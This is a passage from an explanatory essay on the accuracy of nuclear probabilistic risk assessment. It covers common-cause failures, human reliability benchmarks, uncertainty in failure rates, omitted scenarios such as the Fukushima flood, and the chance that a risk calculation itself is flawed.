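The number of shared-cause failures fell markedly between 1980 and 1997, and analysts responded by dropping the early years from their data. But changes at the plants cannot explain all of the movement in the table. The 1991–2005 and 1991–2007 figures share 15 years of data. Even if the two extra years had brought no joint failures, α₂ would have fallen only from 4.1% to about 3.6%, assuming failures arrived at a steady pace. The published value is 2.6%, so the analysts' methods or classifications probably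 changed as well.

When analysts convert events from small groups of parts to fit larger groups, they have to guess how likely the same cause would have been to disable each additional part. They recommended a maximum of 0.85 for this guess until 2003, when they decided that was much too pessimistic and cut it to 0.5.

If each pump fails 1 time in 100, raising β from 3.4% to 9% roughly doubles the pair's failure probability. Leaving β out makes the estimate 4 to 10 times too low, so a rough value of β is much better than none.

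These figures pool every type of equipment. Analysts use them as a starting estimate, called a prior, and adjust it with the record of the particular part. Ma and colleagues found that the published updates from 2007 to 2015 printed one set of priors but used an older set in the calculations. The older set's α₂ for a pair was 4.1% instead of 2.6%, so the estimates were somewhat more pessimistic than the printed priors would have made them.

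For many parts, there is little data for adjusting the prior. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt 2022), which uses failures from 2006 to 2020, includes the turbine-driven pumps in auxiliary feedwater systems, the backup supply that had failed so often before 1980. The first version of the update counted plants with only one such pump, where a joint failure of these pumps is impossible. Only five American plants have two or more. After the correction, the 15 years of data contained no joint failures and at most one single failure, so the estimate for these pumps is almost exactly the prior, which in effect comes from the behavior of other equipment.

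Idaho National Laboratory has since begun to split up the estimates. Its *CCF Parameter Estimates* page offers separate priors for different types of component and separate estimates for different causes of failure. The finer categories should fit each part better, but each category contains fewer events.

### Causes that cross from one system to another

Beta factors usually describe groups of identical parts doing the same job. The Browns Ferry fire disabled different kinds of equipment in different systems, so a beta factor for pumps would not have covered it. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to put each specific shared cause they can identify into the tree as its own event, and to reserve the beta factor for causes they cannot list individually.

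According to WASH-1400, the study allowed for shared causes throughout by setting bounds on their effect. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced, because the team had done this only for event trees that already looked likely enough to matter. Suppose an accident needs three different systems to fail, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The independent calculation gives 1 in a billion, so the analyst drops the sequence before considering shared causes. But if a fire that disables all three systems occurs once in 100,000 years, the sequence should have stayed in.

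The reviewers thought the best protection was to address the causes directly. They listed fire, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions, massive electrical failure, human error, floods and storms, and considered the list mostly known and finite. Assessments have since moved partly in this direction. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance now has sections on shared failures across systems and across neighboring reactors, though the method for neighboring reactors is only interim.

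### People as a shared cause

The same maintenance crew may work on every pump in a group. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention check valves that a crew installed backwards, which went unnoticed because nobody tested them afterwards, and sets of valves left in the wrong position after maintenance. An error that can disable several parts needs the same name everywhere it appears in the fault tree, like the shared electrical supply in the earlier example.

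Successive human actions can also depend on each other. Suppose that in the basic example a supervisor checks whether the operator has opened the emergency valve, and that each, working alone, would fail 1 time in 10. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 100. But the supervisor reads the same instruments, and if the operator has misread them, the supervisor might miss the error half the time. Both would then fail 1 time in 20, five times as often.

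These errors multiply along an accident sequence. If the pumps and the people were independent, the accident frequency would be 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per year. With a β of 0.1 for the pumps and a dependent supervisor, it is 0.1 × 0.00108 × 0.05, or about 54 in 10 million per year. Neither adjustment is extreme, but dependence between the pumps raises the estimate by a factor of about 11, and dependence between the people raises it by a factor of 5.

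WASH-1400 had little data on human performance. Much of it came from outside the nuclear industry, and where data ran out the team relied on expert opinion. Lewis and colleagues defended the use of experience from other complex systems with well-trained staff, and the specialists they consulted thought the human error estimates were well done. The reviewers suspected that the study had overlooked some important human errors, but also that it quite likely gave operators too little credit for stopping accidents. Human error started the fire at Browns Ferry, for example, but people then saved the reactor by improvising under pressure.

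### Can the standard calculation represent dependence at all?

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), engineers associated with Texas A&M University, argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* that the problem is more fundamental than poor values of β. They claim that the standard calculation always underestimates core damage frequency, that nobody can correct the bias, and that regulators should stop using the figure.

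Their starting point is the simple product

core damage frequency = λ × u

where λ is the frequency of initiating events and u is the fraction of time that the protections are out of order. This is right only if initiating events find the protections in the same condition as a visitor arriving at a random moment would. If events tend to arrive when the protections are down, the true frequency is higher. The difference is the average covariance between the protections being down and the rate at which events are arriving at that moment.

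Storms could have this effect. Suppose it is stormy 10% of the time. During storms, initiating events come at a rate of 0.5 a year and the protections are down 1% of the time. In calm weather, the rate is 0.05 a year and the protections are down 0.1% of the time. The averages are λ = 0.095 and u = 0.0019, and their product is 1.8 in 10,000 per year. Calculating storms and calm weather separately and adding the results gives 5.5 in 10,000 per year, about three times as much. The bias can therefore be large, but an analyst who knows about the storms can avoid it by doing the separate calculation.

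The covariance can be negative, because it depends on how often initiating events arrive while the protections are down. If a plant shuts down whenever its backup pumps are out of service, few initiating events will occur while it is unprotected, so the covariance is negative and the simple product is too high. Wortman and colleagues argue that the covariance can never be negative, because an initiating event will not repair broken protections, but their reason applies only to the moment when an event arrives.

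Wortman and colleagues' explanation of the bias also does not match their mathematics. They say the standard calculation ignores events that knock out working protections, and they cite the loss of 12 of 13 emergency generators at Fukushima. But in their model the outcome depends on the state of the protections just before an event, so an event that destroys working protections counts as harmless. The covariance term therefore measures whether events are more likely when the protections are already down. Elsewhere in the paper they accept that the conditions behind the standard formula allow an initiating event to cause the protections to fail.

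Fukushima-type events are still a serious problem for risk assessment. If an initiating event comes once in 10 years and the protections are out of order 1 hour in 10,000, multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 per year. If 1 event in 100 also destroys the protections, the true figure is about 1 in 1,000 per year, a hundred times higher. An event tree can include this dependence, because its probabilities are conditional on the initiating event. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to model explicitly any human action that could both start an accident and damage a safeguard. WASH-1400 did calculate a sequence for the Browns Ferry fire, though its estimate of 1 in 300 may have been poor.

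Wortman and colleagues anticipate this argument and reply that nobody has the data to fill that place, because operating reactors have provided no record of core damage. Near misses provide some evidence. The Browns Ferry fire did not damage the core, but it showed how much equipment one fire could disable. Such events are few, so estimates based on them are very uncertain, and analysts should report that uncertainty. But a wide range of uncertainty does not mean that the estimates have a bias nobody can correct.

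In a companion paper, *Characterizing the Probability Law on Time Until Core Damage With PRA*, Wortman, Kee and Nelson (2020) make a separate argument about aging. The standard calculation uses a constant accident rate, but a real plant deteriorates between repairs. If the constant rate is that of a plant in as-new condition, the calculation must underestimate the risk, because the real rate is never lower and is usually higher. The proof is correct, but analysts usually take failure rates from the operating history of parts of all ages, so the constant rate is closer to an average than to a minimum. If the true rate varies between 1 and 3 in 100,000 per year and averages 2, using 2 throughout gives the right answer over a long period. The calculation does underestimate the risk when the data come from new equipment and the plant is old.

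The 2021 paper recommends that regulators rely on detailed prescriptive rules instead of calculated risk. Rules against shared causes are useful. For example, a rule that keeps redundant cables apart can prevent a fire even if no analyst has assigned it a probability. But Browns Ferry had such a rule when its fire spread, and the plant had not been built to comply with it.

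## How accurate are the probabilities given to single steps?

A fault tree needs a probability for each single failure as well as a description of how failures combine. The central value of that probability estimate may be too low, or its range may be too narrow to include the true value. WASH-1400's estimate for auxiliary feedwater failure seems to have had both faults, since the precursor study later found a rate thirty times WASH-1400's median and well above its upper bound.

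Widening a lognormal distribution around a fixed median raises its mean. Increasing the error factor from 3 to 10 more than doubles the mean. An overconfident analyst who sets the range too narrow therefore underestimates the risk, even if the median is right.

### Expert failure rates

Lewis and colleagues said the error bounds in WASH-1400 were "greatly understated", and some analysts who reused its failure rates took a similar view. Martz (1984), in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*, reports that several reactor assessments had widened the WASH-1400 curves to compensate for bias in the underlying expert estimates. He proposed a statistical model that estimates how much the experts differ while allowing for such bias. Disagreement between experts is a useful sign of uncertainty, but it cannot reveal a mistake they all share.

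Broadening the uncertainty range also can't correct a median that is too low. To bring the precursor study's feedwater figure of 110 failures per 100,000 demands inside the WASH-1400 range, an analyst would have had to raise the error factor from about 8 to 30. The mean would then have risen from about 8 to 31 per 100,000, and the precursor study's figure would still have been three and a half times higher.

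Analysts can test experts by asking them for ranges on quantities whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such quantities, about one true value should fall outside its range. Four or more would fall outside by chance only about 1% of the time, so that result suggests the expert's ranges are too narrow. If all ten true values lie above the expert's medians, the central values are too low. Cooke and Goossens describe a database at Delft University of Technology that holds more than 67,000 probability distributions from 521 experts, in studies that used questions of this kind. Ninety-eight of the experts worked on nuclear questions. The results depend on which questions are asked, and an expert who does well on quantities with known failure counts may do worse on failures that have never been counted.

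### Fifteen teams and one feedwater system

Another way to test an estimate is to have several teams make it separately. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organized four such benchmark exercises, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and accident sequences (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). The human-error exercise had fifteen teams from eleven countries, including teams from utilities, regulators and research institutes (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

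*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes an exercise in which teams studied the feedwater systems of a German pressurised-water reactor and estimated the chance of errors in routine testing and maintenance. Each team first worked in its own way, and the results were almost impossible to compare because the teams had divided the job into different steps. The organizers then told every team to estimate the same two errors: failing to notice a faulty check valve and leaving vent valves open after the test. The estimates still varied widely.

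Finally, the organizers specified one error, failing to notice the faulty valve, and gave the teams the whole analysis except the error's probability. The spread of estimates narrowed but remained considerable. Most teams had experience with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in which the analyst splits a task into small actions and looks up an error probability for each in a set of tables. Teams still sometimes chose different tables, and often chose different entries from the same table.

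Boring and colleagues say that even without the differences in modeling, the estimates differed in many cases by several orders of magnitude. In the hypothetical reactor with two backup pumps, the accident frequency is proportional to the chance that the operator fails to open the valve. If two teams put that chance at 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, their accident frequencies would differ by a factor of 100 even if they agreed about all the equipment.

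Splitting the task more finely did not help. The teams with the most detailed analyses tended to overlook the most important errors, possibly because those errors did not stand out among so many small steps. THERP gave results similar to those of a method that relies on experts' ratings of the working conditions, but this agreement could be misleading because some teams had used THERP to set the scale for the ratings.

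The exercise compared only the teams' single best estimates, some of which might have been compatible if the teams had given uncertainty ranges. The organizers also did not know the true error rates, so the results show that most of the teams must have been wrong, but not which ones, or whether their estimates were too high or too low.

### Predictions against real errors

Boring and colleagues also review an experiment by Kirwan, who compared estimates with error rates from a database of human performance. He gave 30 analysts descriptions of 30 errors and two days to estimate the probability of each. Ten analysts used each of three methods common in the British nuclear industry, including THERP. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the recorded rate, and every analyst had at least 60% within that range.

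Boring and colleagues consider this a high degree of precision. It is better than the benchmark exercise would suggest, but the ranges are still wide. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution centered on the true value and 72% of them fall within a factor of 10, the error factor is about 33. For a chain of three such estimates with independent errors, it would be about 430. That is far below 33 × 33 × 33, or about 36,000, because some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. They would not cancel if one analyst erred in the same direction on every step.

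The analysts also judged their own accuracy poorly and were overconfident about as often as they were underconfident. The errors in the test were mostly slips in maintenance and other routine work, and did not include mistakes in diagnosing an unfolding accident.

Estimates can come close to the average failure rate and still rank conditions poorly. In a study by Zimolong, 48 people ran a simulated manufacturing job under twelve combinations of motivation, workload and information load, and they failed to service a machine in time on 2.9% of occasions. THERP predicted 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on which multiplier the analyst applied, and the method based on ratings predicted 3.7%. But the judges' ranking of the twelve conditions by difficulty had a correlation of only 0.38 with the actual ranking. They expected workload to matter most, but it mattered less than the other two factors. The judges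 were not specialists, and some participants may have delayed servicing on purpose to finish more parts, so this is weak evidence against professional analysts.

The largest test of these probabilities under accident conditions took place in a reactor control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each faced an easier and a harder version of two accidents, a ruptured steam-generator tube and a loss of feedwater. Thirteen teams of analysts, given the same information about the crews and procedures, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at 13 required actions. In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Dang and colleagues compare the predictions with what the crews did.

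Several methods let the analyst assume that once a crew has entered the right emergency procedure, it only has to carry out the steps. But the crews in the simulator kept interpreting instruments and making decisions while they followed the procedure, and leaving this out made many estimates too low. In SPAR-H, a widely used American method, the starting probability of a mistake in diagnosis is ten times that of a mistake in carrying out an action, so an analyst who leaves out diagnosis starts with a total 11 times too low. The operators' main mistake at Three Mile Island was one of diagnosis.

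Some estimates at Halden were too high. SPAR-H multiplies its starting probabilities by large factors for bad conditions, and some of its results were more pessimistic than the crews' performance justified. Methods that asked analysts to work out how a crew might go wrong gave richer descriptions of what would happen, but not always more accurate probabilities. One team's estimates matched poorly for most of the tube-rupture actions, but after receiving feedback on how the crews had performed, the team predicted the loss-of-feedwater results very closely. The feedback may have improved the method in general or only taught the team about these crews.

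Fourteen crews are too few to measure a small probability. If none of them fails at an action, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). The researchers therefore also ranked the actions by difficulty, counting near misses and visible trouble as well as failures. The ranking tests whether a method gives harder tasks higher probabilities, but it provides little evidence about whether an estimate of 1 in 1,000 should have been 1 in 100.

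The NRC has since collected data from plants, simulators, experiments and other industries to support a newer method, though the collection still includes expert judgement. Greco, Podofillini and Dang point out that error rates also vary within the categories that such methods use, because scenarios and plants differ. Plant owners are still considering which method to use. Kancev and Hausherr (2025) examined how the core damage frequency of the Gösgen reactor in Switzerland depends on which of two methods analysts use to model the operators' thinking.

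### Multiplying medians

Suppose an accident needs four independent failures, each with a median probability of 1 in 100 and an error factor of 10. Multiplying the medians gives 1 in 100 million. The mean of each probability is 2.7 times its median, so multiplying the means gives about 1 in 2 million, or 50 times higher.

Both calculations are correct. The product of the medians is the median of the product, so the true probability is equally likely to be above or below 1 in 100 million. But estimating how many accidents to expect requires the mean. Over many systems like this one, a few with very high probabilities would cause most of the accidents.

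The table shows how the gap depends on the error factor. The last column applies to two parts that share the same unknown failure probability.

| Error factor of each step | Mean ÷ median, one step | Mean ÷ median, four independent steps | Mean chance that both of two identical parts fail ÷ square of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 50 | 7.1 |
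| 30 | 8.5 | 5,200 | 72 |

Using means does not remove the effect of overconfidence. If the right error factor is 10 and the analyst uses 3, the mean for four steps will be about 20 times too low, even though every median is correct.

A weakness of the mean is that it depends on the extreme end of the distribution. In the four-step example with an error factor of 10, the mean lies at the 92nd percentile, and 88% of it comes from the worst 5% of cases. Nobody has data on those cases, so the mean relies heavily on the choice of a lognormal curve. Reporting the median and the range alongside the mean at least makes this dependence visible.

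The calculation also works only for small probabilities. A step with a median of 0.3 and an error factor of 10 would have a 95th percentile of 3, which is impossible for a probability. Half of the distribution must lie at or below 0.3 and the rest at or below 1, so the mean cannot exceed 0.65, about twice the median. Using medians therefore causes a much smaller error in a chain of fairly likely steps.

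### Two valves with one unknown failure rate

Multiplying the mean failure probabilities is correct only if their uncertainties are independent, which they are not for identical parts rated from the same data, such as the backup pumps described earlier.

Uncertainty about a failure rate that two parts share raises the estimated chance that both fail. Suppose an analyst thinks a type of valve fails either 1 time in 1,000 or 19 times in 1,000, with equal probability. The mean is 10 in 1,000, and squaring it gives a 100 in a million chance that two such valves both fail. But both fail 1 time in a million if the lower rate is right and 361 times in a million if the higher rate is right, which averages to 181 in a million. The first valve's failure is evidence for the higher rate, so it raises the chance that the second fails from 1% to 1.8%.

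Analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. It differs from a common-cause failure because nothing physical connects the valves. Enough test data to determine the failure rate would eliminate the correlation, but not a common cause such as a shared power supply or a careless maintenance crew.

The beta factor makes the correlation less important. With a mean failure probability of 1 in 100, an error factor of 10 and a beta factor of 0.1, the chance that both valves fail is 1.08 in 1,000 without the correlation and 1.57 in 1,000 with it. The correlation raises the chance by less than half, compared with a factor of seven without a beta factor, because most joint failures now come from the shared cause, and their probability rises only in proportion to the failure rate. The correlation matters most when identical parts are in different systems and the analyst has not modeled any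 shared cause between them.

Modern assessments handle both problems by sampling. The software draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the whole tree, and repeats this thousands of times. To include the correlation, it uses a single draw for all parts whose rates come from the same data. American regulators compare the mean of the results with their limits. Deng (2018) notes that putting mean values into the tree gives about the same answer as sampling, but only if the correlation is left out. An industry guide from EPRI explains how analysts should treat the correlation to meet the American standard for risk assessments.

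Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that people in the field misunderstand which data are correlated, and that the standard treatment of correlation overstates the risk even where it applies. They would treat the data as uncorrelated, which they say is still cautious. This is reasonable if the distribution describes real differences between valves, since two valves could then have quite different failure rates. If both valves share one unknown rate, ignoring the correlation can only lower the estimated chance that both fail, because the average of a square is never below the square of the average.

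Sampling covers only the uncertainty in the input numbers. NRC guidance distinguishes this from uncertainty about the model and about completeness, and a narrow range from the software accounts for neither of the latter two.

### Whole assessments compared

Boring and colleagues describe benchmarks that the Joint Research Centre also ran on chemical plants. In one, eleven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Four considered every plausible break in a pipe or tank and took the frequencies from historical records and engineering judgement. Most of the others searched the process for ways it could go wrong. The results differed between the two approaches and among teams using the same one. Failure frequencies from fault trees differed considerably from those in historical databases.

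Seven teams later analysed an ammonia storage plant in a similar exercise. They differed in how they defined terms such as "likely event", which scenarios they chose and how they ranked them, but they all agreed on the most important hazards. The assessments were therefore a safer guide for an owner deciding which hazard to fix first than for a regulator checking a calculated frequency against a limit.

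None of the chemical exercises compared the results with real accident data, so agreement among the teams on a frequency would not have shown that it was right. Rob Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, notes that defenders of quantitative risk assessment answer its critics by distinguishing good assessments from bad ones, but he doubts that reviewers can reliably tell them apart.

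## How much risk lies in scenarios left out of the tree?

More careful estimates of failure rates improve only the branches that an analyst has drawn. In their 1978 review of WASH-1400, Lewis and colleagues wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building event trees and fault trees. They thought an assessment could still be good enough if the analysts showed, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to risk, though the result would always remain open to doubt and revision.

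A missing route to the accident would join the tree under an OR gate, so leaving it out can only make the total too low. The lower the calculated total, the larger the relative error. Suppose analysts overlook a hazard that would destroy a reactor's core once in 100,000 years. If the calculated core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 per year, at the high end of the plant-specific assessments, including the hazard would raise it by 10%. Sornette and colleagues give 2 in a million per year for the EPR, a newer reactor design, in Finland. Including the same hazard there would make the figure six times as high.

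### Was WASH-1400 complete enough?

Lewis and colleagues counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. They asked whether the WASH-1400 team had stopped calculating too soon, and whether it had known enough engineering to identify every important accident sequence.

The WASH-1400 team had dropped a very large number of sequences as too improbable to matter. A million sequences at 1 in a trillion each would add up to 1 in a million, which is 2% of the study's median but half of the EPR's figure. The reviewers had no reason to doubt the team's claim that the total was small, but they had not checked it. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the team claimed.

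They disagreed about sequences nobody had thought of. Analysts had recalculated several sequences since 1975, and no new one had doubled or tripled the total, but some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Others argued from the operating record that if WASH-1400 had missed a major route to core melt, its precursors should have begun to appear in several hundred reactor-years, and apart from the Browns Ferry fire nobody had recognized any. They concluded that the missing sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten.

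The record counted against a tenfold omission but did not rule it out, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the missing sequences added ten times the WASH-1400 median, or 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, and that nine precursors occur for each accident, as in the hypothetical reactor with two pumps. In 400 reactor-years, one would expect 0.2 accidents and 1.8 precursors, and the chance of seeing no precursors would be about 17%. The argument also depends on engineers recognizing precursors. The rapid cooling at Rancho Seco happened in the same year as the review, but only later did the precursor study estimate that it had a 25% chance of ending in core damage.

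One member, Frank von Hippel, dissented. He doubted that applying the method to something as complex as a nuclear plant could make anyone highly confident that the total risk, known and unknown, was well below the limit set by experience. In 1978 that limit was roughly one accident in several hundred reactor-years. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island brought the American record to one in 432.

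The longer record supports von Hippel's colleagues on the size of the error. Light-water reactors have had core damage about four or five times as often as the WASH-1400 median estimate, and that gap also includes the effects of shared causes and misjudged probabilities, so omitted scenarios probably account for only part of it. But von Hippel was asking how confident anyone could be at the time, which the later record does not settle.

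### The car that would not start

A reviewer of a finished fault tree has to notice what is missing from it. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people do this. They varied the structure of a tree for a car that fails to start and measured how people's estimates changed. They also described the main experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a paper on how people perceive risk.

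The subjects were college students in three groups. One group saw the full tree, which had six main branches and a seventh category for "all other problems". The six branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief. The second group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the third saw one without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. Everyone imagined 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and estimated how many were due to each branch shown, including "all other problems".

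Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of the delays to "other". By their estimates, students who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have assigned 46.8% to "other" if they had noticed the gaps, but they assigned about 16%. Only about a fifth of the missing probability went to "other", and the students spread the rest over the three branches they could still see.

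In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, took the same test and were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

The result suggests that a reviewer who adds a margin for whatever a tree might be missing will add too little. The full-tree group estimated that the three visible branches covered 53% of the delays, so the total for those branches would have to be raised by 88% to cover the rest. The students who saw the pruned tree would have raised it by about 18%.

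Later experiments by Russo and Kolzow (1994), reported in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the risk from causes left out of a tree. People may have trouble thinking of the missing causes, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found that trouble thinking of the causes was the main problem and that unclear categories added to it. The part of the effect due to unclear categories is less of a mistake, because a person who thinks of a corroded cable may reasonably count it under "battery" when the tree has no starting-system branch.

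Knowledge seems to help more than the test on mechanics suggested. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully.

The experiments are weaker evidence about the people who draw the trees. Any competent analyst would include the ignition system. The students also had no reason to search for missing causes, whereas a reactor team can work from earlier assessments, incident reports and lists of hazards. Insensitivity to missing causes should matter most when an expert panel must judge from the finished diagram alone whether it is complete.

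### The dispute of 2000

An analyst can also leave out a risk by taking something for granted in every branch. David Lochbaum, the nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, made this criticism of American reactor assessments in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000). In 1988 the NRC had told plant owners to examine their reactors for weaknesses, and all of them chose to do so with a risk assessment. By 2000 the agency was using such results to let owners cut back on tests and inspections, so an estimate that was too low could increase the danger.

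Lochbaum argued that the analysts assumed plants met every safety rule, had no design faults and were not damaged by age. Yet the owners reported more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems every year, and aging materials had killed four workers. Later the same year, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety rejected most of his criticism in a letter titled *Union of Concerned Scientists Report*.

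The committee answered that a count of design faults is misleading unless someone evaluates their effect on safety. A recent study had found that about 8% of violations of the plants' design requirements had some safety significance in 1990, and about 1% in 1998. A violation had "some significance" if it could change the core damage frequency by several events per million reactor-years.

Those shares are small, but a design fault can go unnoticed for years. Suppose owners find 500 faults a year, each has existed for ten years when found, and each significant one adds 5 per million to the risk at its reactor. With 100 reactors and the 1990 share, the average plant would have four significant faults at any time, adding 20 per million. That would be a large omission for a plant with a calculated frequency of 1 in 100,000, but a modest one for a plant at 1 in 10,000. With the 1998 share, the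 addition would be only 2.5 per million. The ten years and the 500 faults are guesses, but on these figures the committee was probably right about the plants of 1998, and Lochbaum had a better case about those of 1990.

The committee's figures also involve circular reasoning. Analysts use a risk assessment to estimate a fault's effect on core damage frequency, so a fault that matters only through a branch missing from the assessment will look harmless. The cables at Browns Ferry violated a separation rule before 1975, but an analyst whose tree left out cable fires would have found that the violation had no effect on risk.

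Some design and installation faults do enter the calculation indirectly, through the failure rates. When pumps at Turkey Point did not start in 1973 because nobody had installed the fuses, the event counted towards the failure rate of backup feedwater. The committee defended the treatment of aging in the same way. It agreed that risk assessments generally do not model aging explicitly, but held that what mattered was whether the failure rates were realistic, and that inspection programs were keeping them so. This is a good defense for equipment that owners test often, but it is weaker for faults that appear only in the heat, pressure or flooding of a real accident, because routine tests will not reveal them. Lewis and colleagues had similarly noted in 1978 that applying ordinary failure data to extreme conditions takes engineering judgement.

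The two sides also disagreed about the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core, which has no backup if it bursts. Lochbaum wrote that analysts treated vessels as unable to fail, although embrittlement, the gradual weakening of steel by radiation, had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. The committee replied that analysts do consider vessel failure and find it too improbable to matter, since regulations keep it well below 5 per million reactor-years even as the steel ages. That rate is negligible next to a total of 50 per million, but it would matter at a plant with a claimed total of 1 or 2 per million unless it is actually far below 5. Lewis and colleagues had singled out the vessel as a case where expert judgement could go badly wrong, because nobody had experience of such failures.

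Lochbaum's evidence from near-identical plants was harder to answer. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas share a standard design, but in their owners' assessments some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. Watts Bar in Tennessee was first calculated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident than its sister plant, Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after a recalculation. The committee pointed to real differences between sister plants in equipment, procedures and control rooms, and said the NRC investigates the differences when it uses the assessments. It accepted that the choice of analysts and their approach also affect the results. It called the published summaries Lochbaum had used badly out of date, but conceded that he had no choice, because the public could not see the newer assessments.

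The committee agreed that completeness "remains an issue". It thought assessors were unlikely to have missed any major contributor to risk, because so many different people had by then carried out assessments. It also conceded that many assessments covered a reactor only at full power, treated fires and shutdown periods less thoroughly, and left out the pools that hold spent fuel. It did not consider these limits a reason to stop using the method for problems within its scope.

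### One flood at Fukushima

The Tohoku earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 are a test case for the distinction between scenarios that nobody has thought of and scenarios outside an assessment's scope. The earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power, and the tsunami then disabled 12 of its 13 emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors suffered core damage.

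Reactor analysts knew about both parts of this sequence, flooding and station blackout, which is the loss of both outside power and the emergency generators. Lewis and colleagues included floods in their 1978 list of shared causes. In its 2000 letter, the advisory committee listed the American rules on station blackout among the improvements that risk assessment had helped bring about.

According to Sornette and colleagues, risk assessments generally treat a nuclear plant as a closed system, even in a catastrophic accident. Analysts study one reactor at a time in an ideal environment, and countries differ in which outside events they include. An earthquake or tsunami breaks these assumptions because it affects a whole area at once, including neighboring reactors and spent fuel pools.

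A hypothetical plant shows how much one flood can add. Suppose it loses outside power 0.04 times a year, close to the American rate in the 1970s, and has two generators that each fail 1 time in 50, with a beta factor of 0.1. The chance that both fail is

(0.9 × 0.02)² + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0023

so a blackout should happen about 0.04 × 0.0023, or 9 times in 100,000 years. Now add an earthquake that cuts the power and sends a flood over both generators once in 1,000 years. The blackout frequency rises to about 109 in 100,000 years, twelve times the first figure. Perfectly reliable generators would barely lower it, and a beta factor estimated from ordinary generator failures gives no hint of the flood.

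If a tree includes a flood at once in a million years when it really comes once in 1,000, the result is almost as wrong as if the flood were missing. Estimates of how often great earthquakes and floods occur rely on short records of rare events, so for these hazards there is little difference between omitting a scenario and misjudging its probability.

Studying one reactor at a time can also miss the chance of several accidents at once, even when the tree includes the flood at the right frequency and each reactor's core damage frequency is right. If three reactors each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, all three would have core damage in the same year once in a trillion years. One flood that overwhelms the whole site once in 10,000 years gives each reactor the same core damage frequency but makes the triple accident 100 million times more likely. It also removes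 any help the analyst expected one reactor's crew or equipment to give another.

Fukushima is therefore better evidence against treating a risk estimate for one reactor and a chosen set of hazards as the total risk than it is for the claim that analysts cannot imagine how reactors fail.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Every list of hazards will leave some out. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) proposed a way to allow for these without knowing what they are. They wrote about catastrophes that could kill a great many people, and their test case was the safety studies of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva.

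Their starting point is that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, a report gives P(X given A), while the reader wants P(X):

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a risk assessment gives a 1 in a million chance of disaster. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assessment has a serious flaw and that, if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. Then

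P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. More than 90% of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the calculated figure had been 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million, so an assessment a thousand times more reassuring would have lowered the reader's estimate by only 9%.

Ord and colleagues give some evidence that flaws are common enough to matter. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them, after adjusting for the weaker scrutiny most journals receive, and plenty of flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though the stakes are obvious and the arithmetic is simple. For risk analysts, Ord and colleagues consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. At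 that rate, a chain of 100 calculations has almost a 10% chance of containing a mistake, though many mistakes would be too small to matter.

A risk estimate can be wrong because of flaws in the theory, the model or the calculation. In a fault tree, the theory is mostly the rules of probability, the model is the tree with its inputs, and the software does the calculation. Missing branches are flaws in the model. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 90% and the calculation 99%, the whole argument has an 89% chance of being adequate, and nearly all of the doubt comes from the model.

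Ord and colleagues speak of "adequate" models because no model is exactly right. Every large fault tree leaves something out, so the chance that it contains any flaw at all is 1. The formula is useful only after someone has decided how large an error counts as a flaw, such as the factor of two that Lewis and colleagues used.

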